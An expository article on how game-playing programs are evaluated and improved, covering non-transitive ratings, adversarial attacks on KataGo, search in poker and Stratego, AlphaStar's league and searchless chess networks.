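Stockfish's programmers mostly want to know whether a single change helps, so they match the new version against the current one and stop as soon as the result is clear enough. In a simplified version of their test, only game pairs with a winner count. The test compares two hypotheses, that the new version wins 50% of these pairs and that it wins 52%. Each pair it wins adds ln(0.52/0.50) = 0.039 to a running total, and each pair it loses subtracts ln(0.50/0.48) = 0.041. The change passes if the total reaches 2.94 and fails if it falls to −2.94, which keeps the chance of each type of error near 5%. A version that really wins 52% needs about 3,300 decisive pairs on average to finish the test, while one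 that wins 48% fails after about 1,200. The real test uses all five possible scores of a pair, from 0 to 2.

This is efficient, but it measures strength against only one opponent. Suppose C, a proposed new version of A, beats A 70–30 and passes easily, for an apparent gain of 147 points. But against B, A scored 70 and C scores only 30. If the programmers then tried B as a replacement for C, and A as a replacement for B, both would pass, and the programmers would be back at A after three apparent gains totaling 441 points.

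Changes to a real engine are very unlikely to form such a neat circle. Stockfish's programmers also play regular matches against its last official release, which would reveal gains that don't add together. But a milder form of the problem is common. Stockfish 12, for example, gained much more against its predecessor than against Leela.

The public training site for KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, rates each new network in games against a variety of earlier ones. According to the site, the variety is meant to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but the ratings may still be slightly inflated because KataGo networks play only each other. The site has collected more than two million rating games, but these would not reveal a weakness that all the networks share and none can exploit.

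### First place without beating second place

An engine can also win a tournament without beating its closest rival. In TCEC's seventh Swiss event, each engine played 11 two-game matches against opponents with similar scores. Chessdom's *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7* reports that Leela finished first with 15.5 points out of 22 and Stockfish second with 14.5. They drew their own match 1–1. Leela also drew with Ceres, another neural-network engine, and beat its nine other opponents, so its total means it won each of those matches 1.5–0.5. Stockfish finished behind because it dropped more points to lower-rated engines.

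Stockfish clearly beat Leela in the superfinals of seasons 26 and 27, so the order in the Swiss differs from the result of a long match between the two. This isn't evidence of a cycle, because a one-point difference over 22 games is well within chance and the leaders in a Swiss don't all meet the same opponents. Some engines also have a "contempt" setting that makes them avoid drawish lines against weaker opponents, which can win them extra points against the rest of the field without making them any better against their equals.

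In season 29 the same difference worked against Leela, which lost its place in the superfinal to Reckless because Reckless did better against the weaker engines. Organisers have to decide whether a title should go to the engine that scores the most points overall or the one that would beat every other engine in a match. If the results contain a cycle, no engine would beat every other.

### Ratings that allow for cycles

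Balduzzi and colleagues split the results into a ranking part and a cyclic part. For each engine, they average its log-odds of beating each engine in the group, counting zero for itself. The difference between two engines' averages is the ranking part, and the remainder is the cyclic part. In the original example, each engine has one entry of +0.847, one of −0.847 and one of zero. Every average is zero, so the results are entirely cyclic.

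Most real cases would be mixed. Suppose A beats B 70–30 and B beats C 70–30 as before, but C only draws level with A. In rating points, the leads are 147, 147 and 0:

| Match | Actual lead | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A v B | +147 | +49 | +98 |
| B v C | +147 | +49 | +98 |
| C v A | 0 | −98 | +98 |

A is the best engine overall and C the worst, but each engine does 98 points better against the next one in the circle than the ranking predicts. Elo ratings would show only the ranking.

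Multidimensional Elo tries to predict both parts. In its simplest form, each engine has an ordinary rating *r* and two more numbers, *x* and *y*. With ratings on the log-odds scale, the predicted log-odds of engine *i* beating engine *j* are

r_i − r_j + x_i y_j − y_i x_j.

The last two terms swap signs when the engines swap places, so one engine's bonus is always the other's penalty. If *x* and *y* are coordinates on a map, the terms are largest when the two engines lie at right angles as seen from the centre, and zero when they lie in the same or opposite directions. For the three engines in the circle, set all the ratings to zero and space the engines evenly around the centre:

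| Engine | r | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.989 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −0.495 | 0.857 |
| C | 0 | −0.495 | −0.857 |

For A against B, the formula gives 0.989 × 0.857 − 0 × (−0.495) = 0.847, which corresponds to a 70% score. It also gives 70% for B against C and for C against A.

Balduzzi and colleagues tried this on eight Go programs from DeepMind's original AlphaGo tests. Three of them formed a cycle: a version of AlphaGo that used its value network, one that used its policy network, and an older program called Zen.

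| Match | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version v policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version v Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen v value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gave the wrong favourite in two of the three matches, while multidimensional Elo gave the right one in all three. This is an example of learned components changing which programs beat which, as well as how strong each program is. The result is weaker evidence that multidimensional Elo predicts well, because its two extra numbers per program would improve the fit to past results even if the cycle were partly luck.

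The ranking part doesn't solve the separate problem of copies. It averages over all opponents, so a second copy of C would again make B look best. Nash averaging solves this by giving opponents different weights. Suppose two people each secretly pick an engine, and the engines play. Someone who always picks A will lose to someone who picks C, but someone who picks each engine a third of the time will at least break even on average, whatever the other person picks. If both do this, neither can do better by changing only their own strategy, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

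Nash averaging uses these equilibrium probabilities as weights and scores each engine by its weighted average log-odds of winning. All three engines in the circle score zero. If a tester adds a second copy of C, then A and B each keep a weight of one-third, and the two copies of C can split the remaining third in any proportion. The method uses the most even split, one-sixth each, and every engine still scores zero.

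However, the equilibrium can ignore most of the data. If one engine beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and their scores depend only on their games against it. On a list where Stockfish beats every other engine, the hundreds of games between those engines would not affect the scores. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) similarly objects that the method may base a program's evaluation on just a few tasks when results from many more are available. It adds that users can't give important tasks more weight.

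Small changes in the results can also change the weights a lot. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, two programs share the weight equally until a tiny change gives all of it to one of them. Their main test used 20 players, one of them human, on 54 Atari video games. The best programs seemed to have passed human performance, but under Nash averaging the human tied for first. They concluded that the set contained too many games that suited the programs. Someone who cares mostly about typical games could reasonably prefer the ordinary average.

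### Do cycles fade at the top?

If cycles mainly affect weak players, they matter little for ranking the best engines. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that most games people enjoy have this structure. If all the ways of playing a game are stacked by strength, and the width at each level shows how many cycles there are, the stack is shaped like a spinning top. There are few ways to play perfectly and few ways to lose to everybody, but a huge variety of mediocre ways to play, which can beat each other in circles.

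"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that games like chess and Go contain very long cycles of strategies. The proof uses contrived players that identify themselves to each other in code with their first moves, then steer the game to an agreed result. If there is room for *n* bits of signalling before the result is settled, 2^*n* such players can be given any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle that contains them all. In Go, each player can place stones on its own half of the board, which allows about 1,000 bits. Go therefore has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, although nobody would play this way in practice.

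To look for the shape in practice, Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 players for each of several games, including tic-tac-toe and Go on a three-by-three board. The players used alpha-beta search or MCTS with different depths and random seeds, and some were trying to lose. The researchers found the Nash equilibrium of the whole group, removed every player with a positive weight in it as one cluster, and repeated this with the rest. For our three engines plus a fourth that beats them all, the first cluster would hold only the fourth engine, and the second would hold A, B and C. A large cluster means that many players have to be mixed to avoid being exploited.

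The largest clusters were in the middle of the strength range, as predicted. In three-by-three Go, clusters of several players remained even among the strongest. In Blotto, which theorists invented and few people play for fun, the clusters kept growing with player strength.

In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021), Sanjaya, Wang and Yang looked for the same shape in human games. They collected more than a billion games from two chess sites, sorted the players into rating brackets, and calculated how each bracket scored against every other with both colours. They counted the circles of three, in which each bracket beats the next, and measured the clusters. The number of circles and the size of the clusters both peaked between 1300 and 1700, where most players are rated. They suggest that players get stuck there because they have to learn to handle so many different styles.

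The method has some weaknesses. Each bracket averages many people with different styles, so a cycle of brackets isn't a cycle of players, and the averaging probably hides most cycles among players. Where two brackets had never played each other, the researchers filled the gap with Elo's prediction, which contains no cycles. That would make the thinly populated ends of the scale look more orderly than they are.

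Neither study covers engines rated 3600. There is good theoretical reason to expect fewer cycles at that level, because a perfect player never loses a game pair and so can't belong to a cycle. But top engines still lose pairs from TCEC's unbalanced openings, so they aren't close enough to perfect for this argument to rule cycles out. Cycles with small winning margins would also be hard to detect. If each of three engines scored 53% against the next and half the games were draws, each match would need about 550 games before its score was two standard errors above even, but a TCEC league has only a few games between any two engines.

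Both studies also compare existing players. A program trained to beat one particular opponent might succeed despite ranking far below it, and researchers have built such programs in Go.

### Weak programs that beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that follows AlphaGo Zero's design and learned mainly by self-play. They trained another network, the attacker, entirely in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, so that it wouldn't simply imitate KataGo. In its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights.

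The researchers' first attacker exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker set up positions in which KataGo passed while it was still behind under the computer rules in use. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13% of the computation used for KataGo. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until the result was safe, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

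They repeated the training against the corrected program, and this time the attacker found a flaw in how KataGo judges the board. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its winning chance at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

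This attacker used 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. It searched 600 positions a move, and beat KataGo at every level of search that the researchers tried:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

A visit is one pass of MCTS down the tree. At 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than any human, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. The last two rows come from only 50 games each (the 95% interval for the 72% figure is about 58% to 84%), but other tests also show that more search makes KataGo harder to beat.

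The attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats those amateurs. A match score of 97.3% would put the attacker about 620 rating points above KataGo, while its games against amateurs would put it thousands of places lower, so no single rating could describe it.

Search helps less than one might expect because KataGo uses the same network to evaluate the position at the end of each line it searches. If a line stops before the ring is captured, the network misjudges that position as it does the current one, so the search has to reach the capture, or come very close, to detect the danger.

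People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which would normally make a professional unbeatable. The attacker is so weak that it would normally lose every game against strong programs, but it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against.

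Ratings measure a program's average results against the opponents it has faced. Game theorists measure the worst case with *exploitability*, which is how much a player could lose, compared with perfect play, to an opponent designed to beat it. Nobody can calculate this for full-size Go, but each successful attacker gives a lower bound. KataGo's rating had risen for years without revealing the flaw, because self-play rarely produced the positions that exposed it.

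### Attempts to fix KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with these rings to start 0.08% of its training games. The original attacker soon lost all 50 games against a version trained this way that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then extended the attacker's training by about half. It won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

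*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, each against attackers trained specifically to beat it. The first was KataGo's own method, for which its developers had by then increased the share of special starting positions to a few tenths of a percent. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve, with 18% of the defender's games played against the latest attacker. The third was a new program built around a vision transformer, in case the flaw came from KataGo's convolutional network.

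That last idea was plausible. A convolutional network processes the board in small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer suggested that its network might have learned a local way of judging whether stones were safe, which fails when the stones form a large ring. A transformer can connect distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues estimated that their transformer played at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

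The table gives each defence's results at 65,536 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, supplies the figure for December 2023.

| Defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 27% |
| KataGo after more of the same training, May 2024 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 78% |

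The May 2024 version faced a different attacker from the earlier one, so it isn't necessarily easier to beat. Still, KataGo's developers had added positions from the previous attacks to its training, and a new attack worked anyway. All four attackers captured rings. A human would find the differences between their methods minor and the defence no harder, but KataGo's networks didn't generalise from one kind of ring to the next.

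The defences did increase the computation attackers needed, particularly when the defender searched a lot. An attacker trained from an early version, using less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round contest when the defender used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. The attacker that won 42% of games at 65,536 visits used 26% as much computation as the defender.

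Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that didn't use rings. KataGo gives away two stones, apparently to take one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but did much worse against deeper search.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) got better results, though on a narrower test, by alternating convolutional and transformer layers. The attack's success rate fell from 70% to 24% on 24 games that Wang and colleagues had supplied, and the network also played better in normal games. But those 24 games came from attackers trained against KataGo, and known attacks were already easier to defend against than new ones. A low success rate for an attacker trained against the new network would be stronger evidence.

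In August 2026, KataGo's public training run switched to transformers, which its developers describe as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. It isn't known how well they resist a new attacker, and the 2024 results give no reason to expect that the change of architecture will be enough to protect them.

Since both kinds of network have the flaw, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that always plays a copy of itself never faces an opponent with skills it lacks. If both sides misjudge rings, neither will try to capture one, and the training games won't correct the mistake. In theory, some idealised forms of self-play approach a Nash equilibrium, where a player can't be exploited, but KataGo's training evidently stopped short of that. One alternative is to train against a varied group of opponents, including some trained only to find weaknesses,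 as DeepMind did in the league for its StarCraft program AlphaStar. Nobody has yet shown that this would fix a program like KataGo. In the nine-round contest, finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computation as training the defences.

### The same formula for language models

Leaderboards for language models use a rating method from chess. On LMArena, which began as Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry statistical model, which also underlies Elo ratings.

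Votes can form a circle even if every voter is consistent. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The three models get equal ratings, and those ratings mispredict every comparison, as they did for the three engines.

Copies can distort language model rankings too. If a company enters several near-identical versions of a model, any rival that happens to do well against that model will rise. The rankings also shift as the voters and their questions change, so a model that programmers like can climb when more programmers start voting.

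## 2017 to 2025: search in games with hidden information

In chess, shogi and Go, both players see the whole board, so the best move depends only on the current position and the moves that can follow. In poker, neither player sees the other's cards, and the kind of search that works in chess can fail even in tiny games.

Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* uses rock-paper-scissors as an example. Suppose a program chooses first but keeps its choice secret. A good opponent will pick each option a third of the time, so if the program looks one move ahead, it gives rock, paper and scissors the same value, zero. It might then play rock every time, and an opponent who noticed would switch to paper. The value of zero is correct only while the program keeps mixing its choices.

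*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses another game to show why a program can't solve part of the tree separately. Player 1 tosses a coin, looks at it in secret, and then either sells it or plays on. If player 1 sells, they gain $0.50 on heads and lose $0.50 on tails. If player 1 plays on, player 2 guesses the side, and player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

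If player 2 guesses heads with probability *q*, playing on is worth 1 − 2*q* dollars to player 1 with heads and 2*q* − 1 with tails. At *q* = 0.25 these are $0.50 and −$0.50, the same as the sale prices, so player 1 averages zero whatever she does. At *q* = 0.5 she could sell heads for $0.50 and play on with tails for an average of $0, which would average $0.25 overall. If the two sale prices were swapped, player 2's best *q* would become 0.75. The part of the game where player 2 guesses would be unchanged, so a search of that part alone couldn't find either value of *q*.

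### Poker programs without search

Researchers worked mainly on two-player Texas hold'em, in which each player has two private cards. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports an essentially complete solution to the simplest version, in which all bets have a fixed size. The no-limit version has about 10^161 decision points, far too many for such a solution.

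Entrants in the Annual Computer Poker Competition solved a smaller version of poker in advance. They grouped similar hands and rounded bets, so that $101 counted as $100. The program then played against itself using counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which tracks how much better each action would have done than the program's average. Suppose folding would have earned −4, calling 2 and betting 5, and the program chose each a third of the time. Its average was 1, so the regrets were −5, 1 and 4. In the most common version of CFR, the program next picks actions in proportion to their positive regrets, so it would call 20% of the time and bet 80%. In two-player games, the average of these strategies approaches a Nash equilibrium.

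During a match, these programs looked up their actions in a table. Noam Brown recalled in Stanford's *Strategic Games* lecture that teams sometimes trained them for two months on thousands of processors. He said search was impractical because the competition limited computing during play.

Poker researchers measure results per hand in thousandths of a big blind (mbb). The big blind is the larger forced bet. In 2015 Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, lost to four professionals by 91 mbb per hand over 80,000 hands. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) report in *DeepStack* that four programs of this kind, including top entries from the 2016 competition, could lose more than 3,000 mbb per hand to an opponent built to exploit them, four times what a player would lose by folding every hand.

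### DeepStack and Libratus

DeepStack computes a new strategy every time it has to act. It tracks the probability that it would hold each possible hand, given its play so far, and the value the opponent could expect with each possible hand. It then runs CFR on a small tree that starts from the current situation and stops a few actions ahead.

A neural network supplies the values at the end of the tree. It takes the pot, the public cards and the probabilities of both players' hands, and returns a value for every hand that either player might hold, whereas a chess value network returns a single number. CFR changes those probabilities on each pass, so the program reruns the network each time. Moravčík and colleagues trained the main networks on 11 million random poker situations that they had solved. In play, the program searched a tree of about 10 million decision points in less than five seconds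 on one gaming graphics card.

DeepStack beat professional poker players over 44,000 hands. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) object that these players didn't specialize in the two-player game, and that nobody had shown DeepStack beating the best earlier programs.

The poker program Libratus didn't use a neural network. Self-play with CFR produced a "blueprint", a strategy for the whole game that was detailed in the first two betting rounds and coarse in the last two. From the third round at the latest, Libratus replaced the blueprint with a search to the end of the hand that treated every combination of cards separately. Searching to the end from earlier in the hand required too much computation, according to *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018).

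Libratus handled the coin-toss problem by adding an option similar to the sale. For each hand the opponent might hold, its search lets the opponent either play on or take a payoff equal to the blueprint's estimate of that hand's value. If the new strategy let some hand earn more than that payoff, the opponent would play on with it, so the search has to find a strategy that defends against every hand.

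Brown and Sandholm tested this against Baby Tartanian8, which had won the 2016 competition:

| Version of Libratus | Result in mbb per hand (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint with unlikely late-round actions removed | +18 ± 21 |
| Blueprint with search | +63 ± 28 |

Search added 71 mbb per hand to the plain blueprint and 45 to the cleaned-up one. Chance is unlikely to explain either gain. In January 2017, Libratus beat four specialists by 147 mbb per hand over 120,000 hands. Each night during the match, it computed and added responses to up to three bet sizes that the professionals had been using and its blueprint lacked.

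### How large would a program without search have to be?

In the Stanford lecture, Brown said that search made a poker program about seven times less exploitable, while making its blueprint 100 times larger only halved its exploitability. Extending that trend, he estimated that a program without search would have to be about 100,000 times larger to match one with it. His arithmetic is roughly right, since a sevenfold reduction takes about 2.8 halvings, which would require a blueprint about 400,000 (100^2.8) times larger.

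Brown (2026) writes in *RL for LLMs* that the comparison comes from a medium-sized game in the 2017 paper on subgame solving. That paper covers three simplified forms of hold'em. The table gives exploitability in mbb per hand for the version of search that did best in most tests. The small blueprints sort hands into 200 groups, and the large ones into 30,000 in the flop games and 20,000 in the turn game.

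| Game | Small, no search | Small, with search | Large, no search | Large, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 88.7 | 9.6 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Large flop hold'em | 283.7 | 49.1 | 41.4 | 8.8 |
| Turn hold'em | 684.6 | 113.3 | 345.5 | 70.7 |

Turn hold'em fits Brown's description, because a blueprint 100 times larger had about half the exploitability. But in both flop games, a blueprint 150 times larger without search did slightly better than the small one with search. The factor of 100,000 therefore depends heavily on the game, and even in turn hold'em it is a long extrapolation. A blueprint 100,000 times larger than the large one would have 2 billion groups, but there are only about 55 million situations to tell apart after each sequence of bets.

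The benefit of search itself is much better established. It reduced exploitability in all six comparisons, by between 4.7 and 9.3 times.

### Six players

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm introduced in 2019, played six-player hold'em without having to search to the end of the hand. Where the search stopped, it let each remaining player choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand: the precomputed blueprint strategy, or one of three versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. In rock-paper-scissors, this would stop a program from always choosing rock, because the search would include an opponent who switches to paper.

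The blueprint cost about $144 to compute, and Pluribus ran on two ordinary server processors. It won an average of 48 mbb per hand against five professionals over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 25. When five copies played one professional at a time, the copies won an average of 32 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 15. These results are less certain than Libratus's, and neither experiment tested a version without search.

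The competition's table-based programs could not counter this approach, and later programs are much stronger than its champions. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that the poker program GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot, the 2018 champion, by 194 mbb per hand.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which both sides act in real time and see only what their own units can see. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that a player has about 10^26 possible actions at each step, and a game has thousands of steps. AlphaStar used no explicit search. Its network chose each action directly from everything it had observed so far.

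The network first learned to imitate human games, which put it above 84% of ranked players. Self-play was risky as a next step because StarCraft strategies often beat each other in circles, and a program can keep learning to beat its latest version while forgetting how to beat older ones. DeepMind therefore trained a league with three kinds of player:

- Main agents played against themselves and all past players in the league, meeting an opponent more often the more it beat them.
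- Main exploiters played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters played against all past players, to find weaknesses that the whole league shared.

For example, if three past opponents beat a main agent in 60%, 30% and 10% of games, the agent would play them in those proportions. DeepMind periodically reset the exploiters to the network trained on human games so they would find new attacks.

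After 44 days, the league had produced almost 900 players. The final main agents ranked above 99.8% of human players. In a smaller experiment, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1540 to 1824. Plain self-play also produced a high rating, but those agents did worse against their own past versions, a weakness that would not have been visible from the rating alone.

AlphaStar played its ranked games anonymously, so opponents had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games don't test whether people could exploit it in repeated play. Brown and Sandholm had already noted in their Pluribus paper that people learned to beat earlier StarCraft and Dota 2 programs with experience. AlphaStar reached its rank without search, but DeepMind didn't compare it with a version that searched, so its rank doesn't show whether search would have helped.

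A league isn't always necessary either. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network by plain self-play for a simpler real-time war game with hidden information. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

### Stratego without search, then with it

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until the piece fights. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in hold'em, so a program can't list a value for each arrangement as DeepStack does for each hand.

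Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, judged search intractable and built DeepNash to play without it. Instead of using a league, they changed the rewards in self-play to stop the program from going in circles. If an action *a* earns reward *r*, the player who chose it receives

r − η ln(π(a) / π_ref(a)),

and the opponent's reward changes by the opposite amount. Here π(*a*) is the probability that the player currently gives the action, π_ref(*a*) is its probability under a fixed reference strategy, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes it costly to move far from the reference, so the two sides settle down instead of chasing each other. Their new strategies then become the reference, and the process repeats. In simple games, this provably leads to a Nash equilibrium.

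DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the Gravon website and ranked third there. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that most strong players had left Gravon by then, and that DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were playing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

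Sokota and colleagues returned to search with their program Ataraxos. One network proposes moves and predicts results, and a second predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples many possible arrangements of those pieces from the second network and uses the first to play out each candidate move up to 40 half-moves ahead. It then raises the probability of choosing the moves that did well. Ataraxos therefore examines future positions during play, though without growing a tree as MCTS does. With 1,000 playouts, a move took about 1.3 seconds.

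In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1, although Niemeijer knew that it wouldn't adapt to him. If the two were equally strong and the games independent, Ataraxos would win at least 15 of the 16 decisive games in only about one match in 3,900. It then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the world championship.

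Most of the improvement over DeepNash probably came from better training. Ataraxos's network was rated 2095 without search and 2218 with it, a 123-point gap that gives the version with search an expected score of 67% against the version without. If search added the same 123 points against Niemeijer, the network alone would still have scored about 74%, compared with Ataraxos's actual 85%. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, while Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash cost $3 million or more.

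Without search, the network played people in Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side. It beat three of the top four players in 50-game matches, including Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21 with 3 draws. With search, it beat him by 31 to 14 with 5 draws. Counting draws as half a point, it scored six points more out of 50 with search. That is only a little more than one standard error, so these two matches are weak evidence for search on their own.

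Search added far less in Stratego than the 2,130 rating points it added to AlphaGo Zero. Part of the reason may be that good Stratego players have to act unpredictably, which lets weaker players win more often and narrows rating gaps. Ataraxos's search also makes only one adjustment to the network's strategy before each move, which limits what extra computing can add.

### When the search makes wrong assumptions

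Poker and Stratego programs have the exact rules. They can simulate what follows from any move, given assumptions about what is hidden and how the opponent will play, but either assumption may be wrong.

Brown and Sandholm tested a simpler search that assumes the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. In small flop hold'em, with the large blueprint, it cut exploitability from 9.1 to 0.6 mbb per hand, a lower figure than any of the safer methods achieved. In large flop hold'em, it raised exploitability from 41 to 397. An opponent can depart from the blueprint on purpose, which makes the search's estimate of the opponent's hands wrong.

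Ataraxos had a similar weakness. Its search normally includes a penalty for moving away from the network's original choice. Without that penalty, its rating fell to 1733, 362 points lower than without search. The search used the network to simulate the opponent, so it found moves that exploited the network's habits but failed against other players. Poor guesses about the hidden pieces did less damage. When Sokota and colleagues replaced the learned guesses with ones suited to an opponent who moves at random, Ataraxos was still rated 2148, about 50 points higher than without search.

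## 2021 to 2026: networks that play without search, and how much search still adds

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much extra training would make up for missing search in the game Hex. In Hex, two players place stones on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect their own two sides. Comparing one network with and without search, as the researchers did for AlphaGo Zero and Ataraxos, doesn't show this tradeoff.

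Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks of different sizes, on boards from three to nine cells wide. The best ones matched MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards this small. Jones then varied how much the networks searched on the largest board, from one position per move to 512. Ten times as much computation in training let a network play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the computation during play.

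Suppose a program needs 225 units of computation per move to reach a certain strength. With ten times the training, it would need about 15 units, and with 100 times the training, about one. Once the program evaluates only the current position, there is no search left for training to replace.

Search uses compute at every move, so a single round of extra training can save compute overall if the engine plays enough moves. If the original training used as much compute as a million moves of play, the first tenfold increase would use as much as nine million more and save 14/15 of the compute for each later move. The savings would equal the extra training compute after about 9.6 million moves.

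Ten times more training computation was worth about 500 rating points in Hex, but the gain may be different in other games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero programs on the board games Connect Four and Pentago, and their results imply a gain of only about 220 points for the same increase in computation. They couldn't tell whether the games or the shapes of the networks caused the difference.

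### Planning in training and planning in play

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out which position follows each move. DeepMind's MuZero learns a substitute for the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe a network with three parts:

- The first turns the current board or screen into a set of numbers called a hidden state.
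- The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- The third gives a policy and a value for each hidden state.

MCTS then searches hidden states the way AlphaZero searches board positions. The hidden states don't have to resemble a board, because the model is trained only to predict policy, value and reward accurately.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and set a new record on a benchmark of 57 Atari video games. In Go, the trained program benefited from searches of up to ten seconds, about 100 times longer than those in training. In the Atari games, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at about 100 simulations. The policy played these games well even without search, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that it "has learned to internalise the benefits of search".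 They also suggest that MuZero's learned model may have been too inaccurate in Atari for longer searches to help.

Search was still important while MuZero was learning Atari games. A similar network that was trained on *Ms. Pac-Man* without search learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated three uses of search in MuZero. During training, search can supply the move probabilities that the network learns to copy and choose the moves in the training games. After training, it can choose the moves in play. They tested combinations of these uses on eight tasks, scaling the scores so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

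| What the network learned to copy | Who chose moves in training | Who chose moves afterwards | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step look-ahead | Network alone | Network alone | 46.7% |
| Full search | Network alone | Network alone | 68.5% |
| One-step look-ahead | Full search | Network alone | 66.7% |
| Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

Using search in either way during training added at least 20 percentage points, even though the network later played without it. Search after training made a large difference in only two tasks, Go on a nine-by-nine board and Acrobot, which involves swinging up a two-jointed pendulum. Most of the other tasks were video games or simulated movement, so the results don't show how well a network could play chess without search.

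### DeepMind's searchless chess network

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained chess networks to predict the results of Stockfish's searches. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million human games on the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion moves, each labelled with an estimated winning percentage. A single copy of Stockfish would have needed about 24 years to label them all.

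The largest network in "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" was a transformer with 270 million weights. Given a position and one legal move, it assigns a probability to each of 128 ranges of winning percentage after that move. The program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest average winning percentage, without working through the opponent's replies.

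The network found every move of the solution in 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.3% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have memorised the answers. On Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people but only 2299 against other programs. Between two players in the same pool, a 596-point gap would give the stronger one an expected score of 97%.

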